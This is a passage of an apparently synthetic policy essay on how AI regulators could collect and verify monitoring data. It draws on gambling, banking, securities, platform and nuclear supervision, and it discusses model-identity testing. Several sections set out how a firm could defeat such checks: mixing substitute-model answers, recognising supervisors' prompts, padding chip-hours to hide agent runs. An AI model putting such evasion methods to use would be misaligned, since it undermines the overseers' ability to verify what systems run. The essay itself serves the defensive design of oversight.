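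Regulators had to create much of the standard form of a bet, which weakens the contrast. Danish customers can combine three matches in a "2 out of 3" bet, which covers every possible pair. The Danish Gambling Authority didn't add the rule that operators must report this as three separate bets until the May 2024 version of its format, more than 12 years after the first. The same version defines a "move" in a casino game, so that operators know where they may not split a session. AI regulators face similar questions about whether a helper agent counts as a separate run and when a run ends. They can settle these questions by decree, as Denmark did, provided they expect to revise the answers.

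One Danish rule would work badly for AI agents, because it has operators report a casino session only after it is over. An agent can work for days, so its record might arrive after the damage. Denmark's rules for pool games, in which players bet into a shared pot, are a better model. The operator files a record when the game opens, further records as players place bets, a summary after betting closes but before the first match begins, and a final record with the results.

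A firm running an agent could file a record at launch, regular updates and a final record at the end. If the final record never arrived, the node would return a query. Before a safety test, the firm could file a hash of the questions, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It could not then lower the pass mark after seeing the score, but it could still rehearse the test in secret, which is another reason to compare the filed tests with computing records.

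### AI records that regulators could standardise now

A regulator can set a format without first settling what makes an AI model safe. It could start with facts that computers already record or could easily record, and leave people to interpret them.

| Record | Fields a regulator could standardise now | Questions for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Run number, parent run, model version, start and end times, permissions, transcript hash | Did the agent do anything harmful? |
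| Monitor entry | Run number, monitor version, time, share of transcript read, any alarm | Would the monitor have noticed misbehaviour? |
| Computing job | Job number, run number, chips used, hours, account charged | What was the job for? |
| Internal model | Hash of the weights, date, permitted users, safeguards removed | How capable is the model? |
| Safety test | Test version, model version, tools, attempts, pass mark, score | Does the test measure the right danger? |
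| Incident | Time of discovery, model, systems affected, transcripts kept | What caused it, and who is responsible? |

I would begin with agent runs, monitor entries and computing jobs. They share a run number, so a node can match them automatically, and they cover most of the evidence needed to check a company's claim that it monitored every run. The company could also send daily totals of runs, monitored runs and chip-hours for the node to compare with the individual records.

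Consecutive numbering would also help. Danish casinos must report a counter reading from each gaming machine every hour. If the counter only goes up, the reading after a missed report still includes the plays from that hour. The system that allocates computing time could similarly number jobs consecutively, so a deleted job would leave a gap. An agent started outside that system would not get a number.

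The regulator should expect a long trial. It could give firms a validation tool, as Denmark does, and test several weeks of real data before relying on the feed. It could also have the node send a query to any firm that puts more than a small share of its runs in a category such as "other", since a firm could otherwise meet the format requirements while revealing almost nothing.

Enforcement would be harder for AI than for gambling. A Dutch operator cannot launch its games until the regulator has acknowledged its vault, whereas AI developers can generally release a model without a comparable licence. Even when threatened with suspension, Holland Casino did not quickly fix its data, and it kept its licence throughout the dispute. A regulator would probably hesitate even longer before withdrawing a model that millions of people use. Modest daily fines for late or unusable data would be more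 credible, and the regulator could impose them without first proving that the model was dangerous.

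## Supervisory data access in finance, online platforms and nuclear power

A gambling regulator sees little beyond the data its format requires. American bank examiners, by contrast, work on the principle that the supervisor may see everything. Supervisory access in securities trading, social media and nuclear power falls somewhere between the two.

### The bank examiner's right to see everything

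US law lets the examiner of a national bank (one with a federal charter) make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The examiner doesn't need grounds for suspicion or a court order. The bank holds the records, and examiners read them on site or ask for copies. Most banks get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are fairly small and in good condition. The largest have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. Every bank also files a standard financial return each quarter.

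Examiners use their access to check the records behind that return. They might sample loan files to see whether the borrowers can repay, or read the minutes of the committee responsible for overseeing a trading desk. An AI supervisor with the same right could test an internal model as a yearly routine, whereas the European Commission needs one of two legal grounds to evaluate a model.

Banks get some protection in return. A bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else. AI companies would probably want the same protection, since claimants could use a frank internal analysis of an incident against them in court.

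Full access to a bank's data has not been enough to prevent failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses, but they had also identified many and not made the bank fix them quickly. More data would have done little to speed up those fixes. The right of access also depends on the bank's cooperation, and JPMorgan once withheld reports that examiners relied on.

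### Rwanda's daily pull

The National Bank of Rwanda, the country's central bank, developed an electronic data warehouse in 2017 that pulls data from financial firms' systems, some of it daily. At launch it covered eight banks, three microfinance institutions, two money transfer operators and one mobile network operator, according to the World Bank's *Leveraging ‘suptech’ for financial inclusion in Rwanda*. Central Banking's *African countries leveraging data for regtech* describes the warehouse as used to supervise more than 600 institutions, but not all of them are connected automatically. According to *Regulatory and Supervisory Technologies for Financial Inclusion*, savings and credit cooperatives lacked suitable IT systems, so the central bank still let them report in Excel.

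Kamali (2022), the central bank's director of statistics, writes in *Remittance Data Reporting* that the bank's reasons for automating include faster and more detailed data and less work for firms, which would no longer have to add up the figures themselves. This also helps with verification, because a supervisor that receives the transactions instead of only a total can do the sum itself rather than trust the firm's arithmetic.

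Rwanda's central bank pulls data from tables that firms have prepared. National Bank of Rwanda's *Directive No 2500/2018* (2018) requires firms to load their data into set templates, with deadlines that range from daily to quarterly, and provides for flags that mark data as ready for extraction. Software validates the data, and firms that break the rules face a scale of fines. Validation can catch an impossible date or a missing field, but not a transaction that the firm never put in the template. A separate regulation, National Bank of Rwanda (2018), addresses part of this weakness by requiring robust core IT systems and validated data sources.

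The clearest public benefit so far is better statistics. CGAP's *Granular Data for More Equitable Financial Systems* describes a dashboard with weekly figures on people's access to finance, which the authorities had previously measured with an infrequent survey. There is much less public evidence about whether pulling this data has exposed misconduct.

For AI, the important design choice is where the regulator's software connects. If it reads the system that allocates computing time, the company has little opportunity to edit the list of agent runs. Collecting a table that the compliance department prepared is hardly different from a push system. Rwanda's Excel option is also worth copying for small AI developers that could not afford an automatic connection.

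### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US stocks temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000, according to Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Regulators struggled to work out what had happened because the records were scattered across many markets and systems. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single record of all orders.

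The result is the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges send their data to a central repository run by a FINRA subsidiary, and brokers must normally report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can query the repository.

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to an exchange. The broker reports that it received the order and sent it on. The exchange reports that the order arrived and that a trade followed. Each report carries an identifier, which the repository uses to link the reports into a record of the order from receipt to trade. If the broker leaves out its report, the exchange's report has nothing to link to.

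When a developer's agent uses another business's systems, an AI regulator could get a similar effect by matching the developer's log against that business's log.

The audit trail also covers orders that never became trades. The SEC's older request system, electronic blue sheets, contains only completed trades, so it is little help in investigating spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. An AI regulator would likewise want records of failed attempts, such as an agent's blocked attempt to reach the open internet.

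Collecting so much has been expensive. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the system with the plan it approved in 2016:

| | 2016 plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | about 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | over $248 million in the first 2025 budget |

At the 2024 volume, that budget comes to only about $1.60 per million records. The cost problem came largely from volume, which the planners underestimated by a factor of ten. Options quoting, for instance, grew almost 28-fold between January 2017 and March 2025. Agents that launch other agents could similarly increase the volume of an AI regulator's data.

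The budget for 2026 is about $156 million. In March the SEC (2026) also let the operators delete data older than three years and relaxed their processing deadlines. A two-level feed would avoid most of these costs, because the transcripts would stay with the firm.

Privacy has been at least as contentious as cost. The original plan included customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The SEC dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it let the operators delete the customer details they already held. Each customer now appears under a code that works across brokers, and officials have to request names separately. This is similar to the Dutch vault's use of pseudonyms, but the SEC adopted it only after years of argument. A central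 store is also a tempting target for hackers, who have already broken into the US bank regulator's email.

Investors have sued over the SEC's authority to require the audit trail, partly on Fourth Amendment grounds. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out an order on how to fund it, and opponents challenged the replacement order in March 2026. The system became fully operational only in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Less than two years later, the SEC began a review that, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, covers whether to eliminate it. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants to keep it. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the system and pay for it from its own budget.

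An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by starting with a few data fields, leaving out users' identities and deciding before the data arrive who will pay.

### When a supervisor can trust a shared ledger

The audit trail requires firms to send a copy of what they did. Auer's *Embedded supervision* (2019, revised 2022) proposes that supervisors instead check compliance by directly reading the blockchain on which financial firms trade digital tokens. To check whether a bank has enough capital, for example, the supervisor's software could add up the bank's positions and apply the official risk weights. The blockchain updates as firms trade, and encryption limits each authority to the transactions or totals it needs.

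This works only if nobody can profitably rewrite the ledger. In Auer's model, third parties called verifiers approve each new block of contracts and put up a deposit, which they lose if they approve a conflicting version. A trader who has lost heavily might bribe them to undo the block. The ledger is "economically final" when such a bribe could never pay:

βNc ≤ v(s + f)

N is the number of contracts in the latest block, c is the most a party can lose on one of them, and β is the share still open one block later. There are v verifiers, and each would lose a deposit s and a fee f. The left side is the most the losing traders could save by undoing the block, and the right side is what they would have to pay the verifiers to do it.

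Supervision gives traders another reason to cheat. If a loss leaves a bank short of capital, the bank may have to raise money from shareholders, which costs more than borrowing. Auer calls the largest extra cost per contract r. A supervisor who reads the ledger in real time can trust it if

v > βN(r + c) / [s(1 + δ)^L]

where δ is the return that a deposit could earn elsewhere in the time it takes to add one block, and L is the number of blocks for which it stays locked. Competition sets the fee just high enough to replace that lost return, so s(1 + δ)^L equals s + f. In words, the verifiers must have more to lose than the traders could gain by escaping both their losses and the regulatory costs.

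Suppose a block has 1,000 contracts, 90% of them are still open one block later, and nobody can lose more than €1 million on any of them. Undoing the block could save the losers up to €900 million. If each verifier would lose €10 million, 90 verifiers are enough. Suppose regulation also adds up to 4% to the cost of a loss, as in an example from Auer where debt costs 2% and equity 6%. The possible gain rises to €936 million, and the market needs 94 verifiers.

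The supervisor can avoid extra verifiers by waiting. Deposits stay locked while contracts settle, so older blocks have more money protecting them than they need. With a delay of one block, the existing deposits suffice if r < c(1/β − 1). In the example, this allows a regulatory cost of up to about 11% of the loss, well above the 4% needed. The supervisor would still see the data immediately but apply the capital rule to the position as of one block earlier.

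### Why an AI firm's log fails the condition

An AI company writes its log alone, with no outside verifiers, so v is zero and the condition fails whenever the company could gain anything by altering a record.

A regulator could try to create verifiers by requiring a cloud provider and an auditor to countersign each hour's log and put up a deposit. The deposits would have to exceed whatever the AI company could gain by altering the log, which might include avoiding a fine of several hundred million euros, and few auditors could afford that.

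The deposits would also fail to deter a company from leaving agent runs out of its log. Auer's verifiers lose their money if they approve two conflicting histories, which anyone can prove by producing both. A company that omits a run from the start produces only one history, so the penalty would not apply. An agent run, unlike a trade, may also have no other party to complain that it is missing.

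Auer recognises a related limit in finance. A bank that trades on the ledger may also trade elsewhere, and its managers must still report whether it does. The legal system also has to guarantee the link between a token and the asset it represents.

His point about incentives applies directly to AI, however. Engineers have a reason to keep an accurate log when they use it to find bugs. Once a fine depends on the same log, the company has a reason to falsify it, so regulation may make a previously reliable record less reliable.

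### The EU's access to platforms and their algorithms

Social media is a closer parallel to AI than share trading is, because the supervisor has to understand how a company's software behaves. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company holds the data, but on a reasoned request it must give the European Commission what is needed to assess compliance and explain how its algorithms work, including the recommender systems that choose what users see. The Commission can also carry out inspections, order access to databases and algorithms, and require a company to preserve documents. Independent auditors check compliance every year at the company's expense.

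On 17 January 2025, the Commission used several of these powers on X. It gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial APIs so that Commission staff could directly examine content moderation and the spread of posts.

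The preservation order would suit AI well, because companies keep changing their software while investigators study it. A description of an algorithm written in January may not account for what users saw in June. An AI regulator could require a company to keep each version of a monitor, so that an evaluator could later test the one that was running when an incident occurred.

Because other customers also use a commercial API, the Commission could compare its results with theirs to see whether X was treating it differently. An AI regulator could do the same with ordinary customer accounts. But an API mainly shows the system's outputs. Investigators would need internal documents or experiments to tell whether a post spread because the algorithm promoted it or because users kept sharing it.

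These demands have not quickly resolved the Commission's investigation into X's recommender system. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other violations, namely its misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The recommender investigation remained open, and the Commission widened it in January 2026.

The Act also created a standing feed, through which platforms must send a public database their reasons for each decision to remove or restrict content. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. A node could routinely compare an AI company's feed with its published safety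 reports in the same way. This would catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones, since a dishonest company could make its feed and reports agree.

### Nuclear instruments that the operator cannot touch

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and states report these accounts to the IAEA. The agency compares them with what its inspectors find and measure at the plant, and with readings from its own instruments.

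Some of those instruments run day and night without an inspector present. At a research reactor, for example, sensors measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The agency can use these readings to work out how much power the reactor produced, and so how much plutonium formed in its core (IAEA, 2014). If the state agrees, the readings go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office. Otherwise, inspectors review or collect them at the plant.

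The agency also receives data on the equipment's condition, which lets it respond to signs of trouble before a component fails. It uses duplicate sensors and backup batteries because a gap in the data can force inspectors to verify the material again. An AI node would need similar signals from its own collection software so that the supervisor could tell whether a lack of data meant no activity or a broken connection.

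Innocent events can cause gaps too. At one facility, workers brought in a toolbox large enough to hold nuclear items and blocked a camera's view with it. Inspectors had to re-establish the inventory, and the operator switched to smaller toolboxes. AI companies could reduce false alarms by announcing maintenance in advance, though a company could also schedule maintenance to hide something.

Remote instruments have been most valuable where inspectors could not go. The IAEA reported that its surveillance, measurement and sealing systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It said they played a vital role where inspectors' physical access was reduced, particularly in Ukraine.

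Nuclear safeguards still depend on the state's cooperation. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access to the affected sites, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). Another IAEA document records that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026). An AI supervisor should likewise query the firm when a data feed is cut off.

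### What the IAEA requires before it trusts a shared instrument

The IAEA sometimes uses instruments that belong to the operator or the state. This can save money, reduce people's exposure to radiation and provide data that the agency could not get otherwise. Using these instruments is the closest nuclear equivalent to a regulator relying on an AI company's own logging system.

The agency assumes that its partner might cheat. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes an adversary with a government's resources that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. This adversary can obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on and make perfect counterfeits of damaged enclosures. Tolk and Zendel report that without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when people ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the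 agency's data or equipment.

Before relying on shared equipment, the agency requires several safeguards:

- **Review:** experts look for vulnerabilities in the system as the two sides will actually use it, and a senior IAEA official approves each arrangement.
- **Seals:** the sensor, and any cable that carries unsigned data, sit inside enclosures that reveal tampering.
- **Signatures:** the equipment signs the data before they leave the enclosure, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed on the way.
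- **Control:** the operator can touch the equipment only when an inspector is present, and the IAEA approves and installs software updates.

It is best to sign data close to the sensor. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a system with long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised the readings. As a result, several hundred metres of protective conduit had to be fitted in a finished plant. Signed data can travel over ordinary cables, and in at least one case the host country's own computers store them.

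In an AI data centre, this would mean that the measuring device signs its record of network traffic or power use before the company's software can filter it. Retrofitting could be expensive here too, so a regulator should specify the measuring points before companies build their next data centres.

The IAEA also tries to get the operator's declaration before it shares a measurement. Suppose a container holds 100 kg of material, but a small measurement error makes the instrument show 99.5 kg. An operator who saw that reading first could declare 99.5 kg, which would match the instrument and leave half a kilogram off its books. An AI company should similarly declare its agent runs and the chip-hours they used before it sees the regulator's measurement. If it knew the regulator had measured 168,000 chip-hours, it could hide unlisted runs by inflating the hours of the listed ones to reach that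 total.

These precautions burden an honest operator, which may have to wait for IAEA staff to repair a broken instrument and may never see some of the data. When equipment falls short of the requirements, the agency can still use its readings as a consistency check. An AI regulator could use a company's internal dashboards the same way.

### Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relies on resident inspectors, who work at the nuclear plants it regulates. It began stationing them there in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has normally assigned at least two to each operating site. The plant keeps the records and instruments, and the inspectors watch operations, walk through the buildings and read documents on most working days.

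NRC rules entitle its inspectors to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An embedded assessment at an AI company offers similar access, but METR's evaluators needed the company's invitation. NRC inspectors also work for the regulator, which has traditionally moved them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant.

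Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, with inspectors based at the site throughout. A resident inspector at an AI company might overlook a slow decline in a monitor's accuracy, which regular automatic tests would be more likely to catch. But an inspector could hear over lunch about a group of agents that nobody had connected to the node.

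### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who holds and moves the data | How often | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling vaults | Operator stores, regulator collects | Daily or more often | Define each field and test the data before relying on it |
| US bank examination | Bank holds, examiners read or request | Yearly, or all year at the largest banks | Give officials a broad right to follow up, and make firms fix what they find |
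| Rwanda's data warehouse | Firm prepares, central bank pulls | Daily to quarterly | Connect to the original system, not a prepared table |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers and exchanges push to a central store | By the next trading morning | Match reports from both sides, and limit volume and personal data early |
| Embedded supervision (proposed) | Market keeps a shared ledger, supervisor reads it | Real time or after a short delay | A ledger needs outsiders who lose money if somebody rewrites it |
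| Digital Services Act | Platform holds, Commission requests; platforms push moderation decisions | Mostly on request | Preserve each software version and compare the feed with public reports |
| IAEA instruments | Sealed devices record, agency receives or collects | Continuous measurement | Sign data at the source and get the firm's declaration first |
| NRC resident inspectors | Plant holds, inspectors look for themselves | Most working days | Put people on site to find what the feed leaves out |

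## When the firm controls the reporting channel

Most of these regimes rely on the regulated firm to produce or pass on at least some of the data. The reporting channel is the whole path from an event inside the firm to the supervisor's copy of the evidence. It has five stages, and a firm that controls one of them can mislead the supervisor even if the other four work perfectly. For the claim that a monitor read every agent run, the stages are:

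| Stage | What a firm in control could distort | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Which machines and agents the monitor covers, and the conditions of any test | Instruments the firm cannot adjust, and checks during ordinary use |
| Recording | Whether a run gets an entry, and whether the entry is true | A second record that comes to the supervisor directly from an outsider |
| Selecting | Which runs, models and weeks the firm reports, and in what words | A sample that the supervisor draws from a sealed list |
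| Sending | Whether files arrive on time, complete and unaltered | Numbered, signed files on a fixed schedule, with an alert for any gap |
| Showing | Which model or system answers the supervisor's tests | Tests that look like ordinary use, and proof of the model's identity |

Safeguards late in the channel can't correct errors or omissions from an earlier stage. If the monitor never covered a group of machines, the firm can truthfully record, seal and sign a log that leaves them out.

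### How outsiders exposed four companies

Volkswagen's diesel cars met US limits on nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to drive a few diesel cars with portable instruments on board. The council did not particularly suspect Volkswagen and hoped to show that diesel cars in America were clean. The results came out in 2014 and prompted regulators to run their own tests. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015.

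The accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, included €1.9 billion in bank balances that probably never existed. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, EY, relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. By 2020 the money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines. That June both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents showing otherwise were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

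A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that JPMorgan Chase had left the performance of a huge derivatives portfolio out of its standard reports to its federal examiners. The portfolio's "London Whale" trades lost at least $6.2 billion. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had also stopped the daily profit-and-loss reports on the investment bank for a time, but a different unit made the trades, so this did not itself hide them. Some monthly reports from the unit that made the trades also failed to arrive, and the examiners didn't notice. They learned how large the trades were from newspapers in April 2012, after other traders had spotted them in the market.

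A node would have caught part of this, since even simple software can detect that a monthly file is missing. It would not have detected that a portfolio was missing from a file that arrived on time, unless the format had a field for it.

In December 2014, officials in Portland, Oregon, tried to order Uber rides because the company was operating there without permission. Uber showed them a false view of its app, and the city later counted 29 refused requests. The *New York Times* exposed the practice in 2017 with the help of current and former employees. The inspectors had posed as ordinary customers, so a supervisor of AI firms can't assume that using an ordinary customer account will prevent similar deception. It would also need to compare its results with those of real customers, whom the firm has no reason to single out.

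The official channel did not reveal the deception at any of the four companies. These cases can't show how often this kind of deception works, because they don't include companies that were never caught.

### The auditor's rule for outside confirmation

Auditors had a rule against relying on evidence like Wirecard's long before the company collapsed. Under International Standard on Auditing 505, an auditor who asks a third party to confirm a fact must keep control of the request. The auditor decides what to ask and who should answer, checks the address, sends the request and must receive the answer directly. A bank letter that the company forwards doesn't count as an external confirmation, even if it is genuine.

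The standard also lets auditors leave the amount blank in the request, so that the bank has to look it up instead of agreeing to a figure it hasn't checked. Fewer people may reply, though, because a blank request takes more work to answer.

An AI supervisor could apply the same rule to computing time. The node would request the developer's chip-hours for the past week from the cloud provider, without including the developer's own figure. It would send the request to an address the regulator had found itself. The provider would sign its answer and return it directly to the node. Automation would remove most of the extra work, and programmers could make the node reject any confirmation that came through the developer, whereas an auditor under time pressure might accept one.

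The rule works less well if the third party has an interest in the result. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, so they are less independent than a bank that only holds a deposit. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no provider to ask, and the regulator would have to rely on sealed meters or on the electricity supplier, whose figures would be much coarser.

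### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Selection is harder to judge when a firm has a plausible reason for holding evidence back. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance, and METR also interviewed staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

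Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made the work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on the evaluators' judgement much more than they ideally would.

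METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR stated in its report on four companies that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

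The assessment includes an example of how a true statement can hide useful information. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A supervisor can avoid this problem by requiring companies to report the estimate and its range as numbers, instead of stating which side of a threshold they are on.

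*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models make this argument very hard to sustain. This is another reason to require a list of every model, released or not. Brinsa considers the date a model became available to most employees one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

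Even with all the data, the result would depend on the method of analysis. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models. When the evaluators changed their assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A supervisor that received only one of these estimates could not tell how much it depended on the assumption.

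A supervisor can receive secrets under a duty of confidentiality, so it would normally be in METR's position rather than the reader's. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full assessment. But METR's position also had weaknesses. Anthropic could decline individual requests, just as OpenAI set limits on the evaluators it hosted. METR also worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Its access helped a lot with selection, but Anthropic still largely controlled measuring and recording.

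Courts and outside experts would depend on the supervisor's judgement, so a supervisor should explain how secret evidence affected its findings. METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report offers a model. METR read the unredacted report and examined whether the company's reason for each of the five redactions was accurate, and whether the redacted passage affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the company.

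### Is the tested model the one in use?

When a node tests a model through a connection the developer provides, a different model could be answering. This might be innocent. For example, the developer might handle heavy load by switching some requests to a quantised version, which uses less precise weights to save memory and computing power.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but correctly reported details such as their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model give another model's name.

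A better approach is to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and another 10 from the service under test. That makes 250 answers from each.
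3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Compute D = a + b − 2c, where a is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, b is the average between two from the service, and c is the average between one from each.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy. If the service's D is higher than 95% of these values, treat the two models as different.

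Suppose answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught quantised and watermarked versions 77.4% of the time in the median case. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output to recognise the text later.) The test detected swaps to an entirely different model more easily. Among 13 models, it caught every swap except those within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

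In routine supervision, a weekly test at the 5% significance level would wrongly flag an honest service two or three times a year. If the node raised an alarm only when two independent tests agreed, false alarms would fall to about one every eight years, but the detection rate in the median case would also fall, from 77% to about 60%.

The test suits a supervisor well because it requires only the model's answers, not its weights. The node could compare answers from its own test connection with answers from the model that customers use, provided both had the same settings and instructions. For an internal model, an inspector could collect the second set of answers at an employee's computer.

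### When a firm tries to defeat the comparison

A dishonest firm could mix answers from the right model with answers from a substitute. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantised version, the test detected the mixture only about as often as it raised a false alarm. On smaller models, even without mixing, it usually caught the quantised version only about 5% of the time. This is far below the median Gao and colleagues reported, so a supervisor should measure the test's error rate for each model it wants to check.

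A supervisor could partly overcome mixing by collecting more answers. D estimates a squared distance, so if a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected D is q² times what it would be if all of them did. At 20%, D is one twenty-fifth as large, and the node would need roughly 25 times as many answers for the same chance of detection. That means 6,250 answers instead of 250, which would still cost only a few dollars at the prices Gao and colleagues paid. At 1%, the node would need about 2.5 million answers.

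Larger samples also pick up harmless differences. Two honest providers may run the same weights on different software and get measurably different answers. An official should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask the firm what changed.

Collecting more answers does not help if the firm can recognise the supervisor's prompts, because it could then send those prompts to the right model and everyone else's to the substitute. Familiar benchmark questions are especially easy to spot, so the node needs new prompts that resemble ordinary use, sent from accounts the firm cannot link to the regulator.

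Log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, would give the node more information per answer. They are sensitive enough to reveal small changes in the weights. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software method, but not accurate enough to be conclusive, because they also vary a little with hardware and software. In March 2025, Anthropic's public interface did not provide them. A regulator with the EU's powers could probably demand them as part of its technical access, but it would still need a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

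### Re-running outputs and attesting to weights

A supervisor can take an output from the firm's records and run the same input again, rather than collect new answers. The two outputs usually won't match exactly, even if the model is the same. When Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts through two models on their own machines and through the same models at commercial providers, none of the outputs matched exactly, even with random sampling turned off. Small rounding differences can change one token, which then changes everything after it.

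In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues describe their company's system for removing these differences. It fixes the type of chip, the software, the driver and the random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), so that the same request should always produce the same bytes. The operator signs hashes of the request and the output, and stores an encrypted copy of both. For a limited period, anyone can demand a re-run on protected hardware, and an operator whose output doesn't match forfeits a deposit. A regulator could skip the deposits and public challenges, and re-run a random sample of the encrypted records itself.

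Random re-runs would detect mixing far more efficiently than the statistical test. If a substitute produced 20% of the recorded outputs, each re-run would have a 20% chance of finding one, and 20 re-runs would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of finding at least one. The statistical test would be less likely to detect the mixing even with thousands of answers. If the system works as designed, an honest firm would pass every re-run unless it had changed a chip or driver without recording the change.

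Re-running an agent is harder than re-running a chatbot because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and that may change between runs if, for example, a website is updated. The firm would therefore have to keep every tool response and feed it to the model again. Alves and colleagues allow for this with a Merkle root that fixes the outside documents and tool outputs used for a request.

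A dishonest firm could still log outputs from the declared model while sending customers answers from something else. To catch this, the supervisor could ask some customers for the answers they received and check them against the sealed log. For an internal agent, the supervisor could compare the log with the code the agent wrote or the messages it sent.

Attested weights let the supervisor check which model the firm is running while it is in use. The firm runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. The hardware signs hashes of the weights and the software, and the node compares these with the hashes the firm has registered. If the environment also signs each answer, the supervisor can tell which model produced it.

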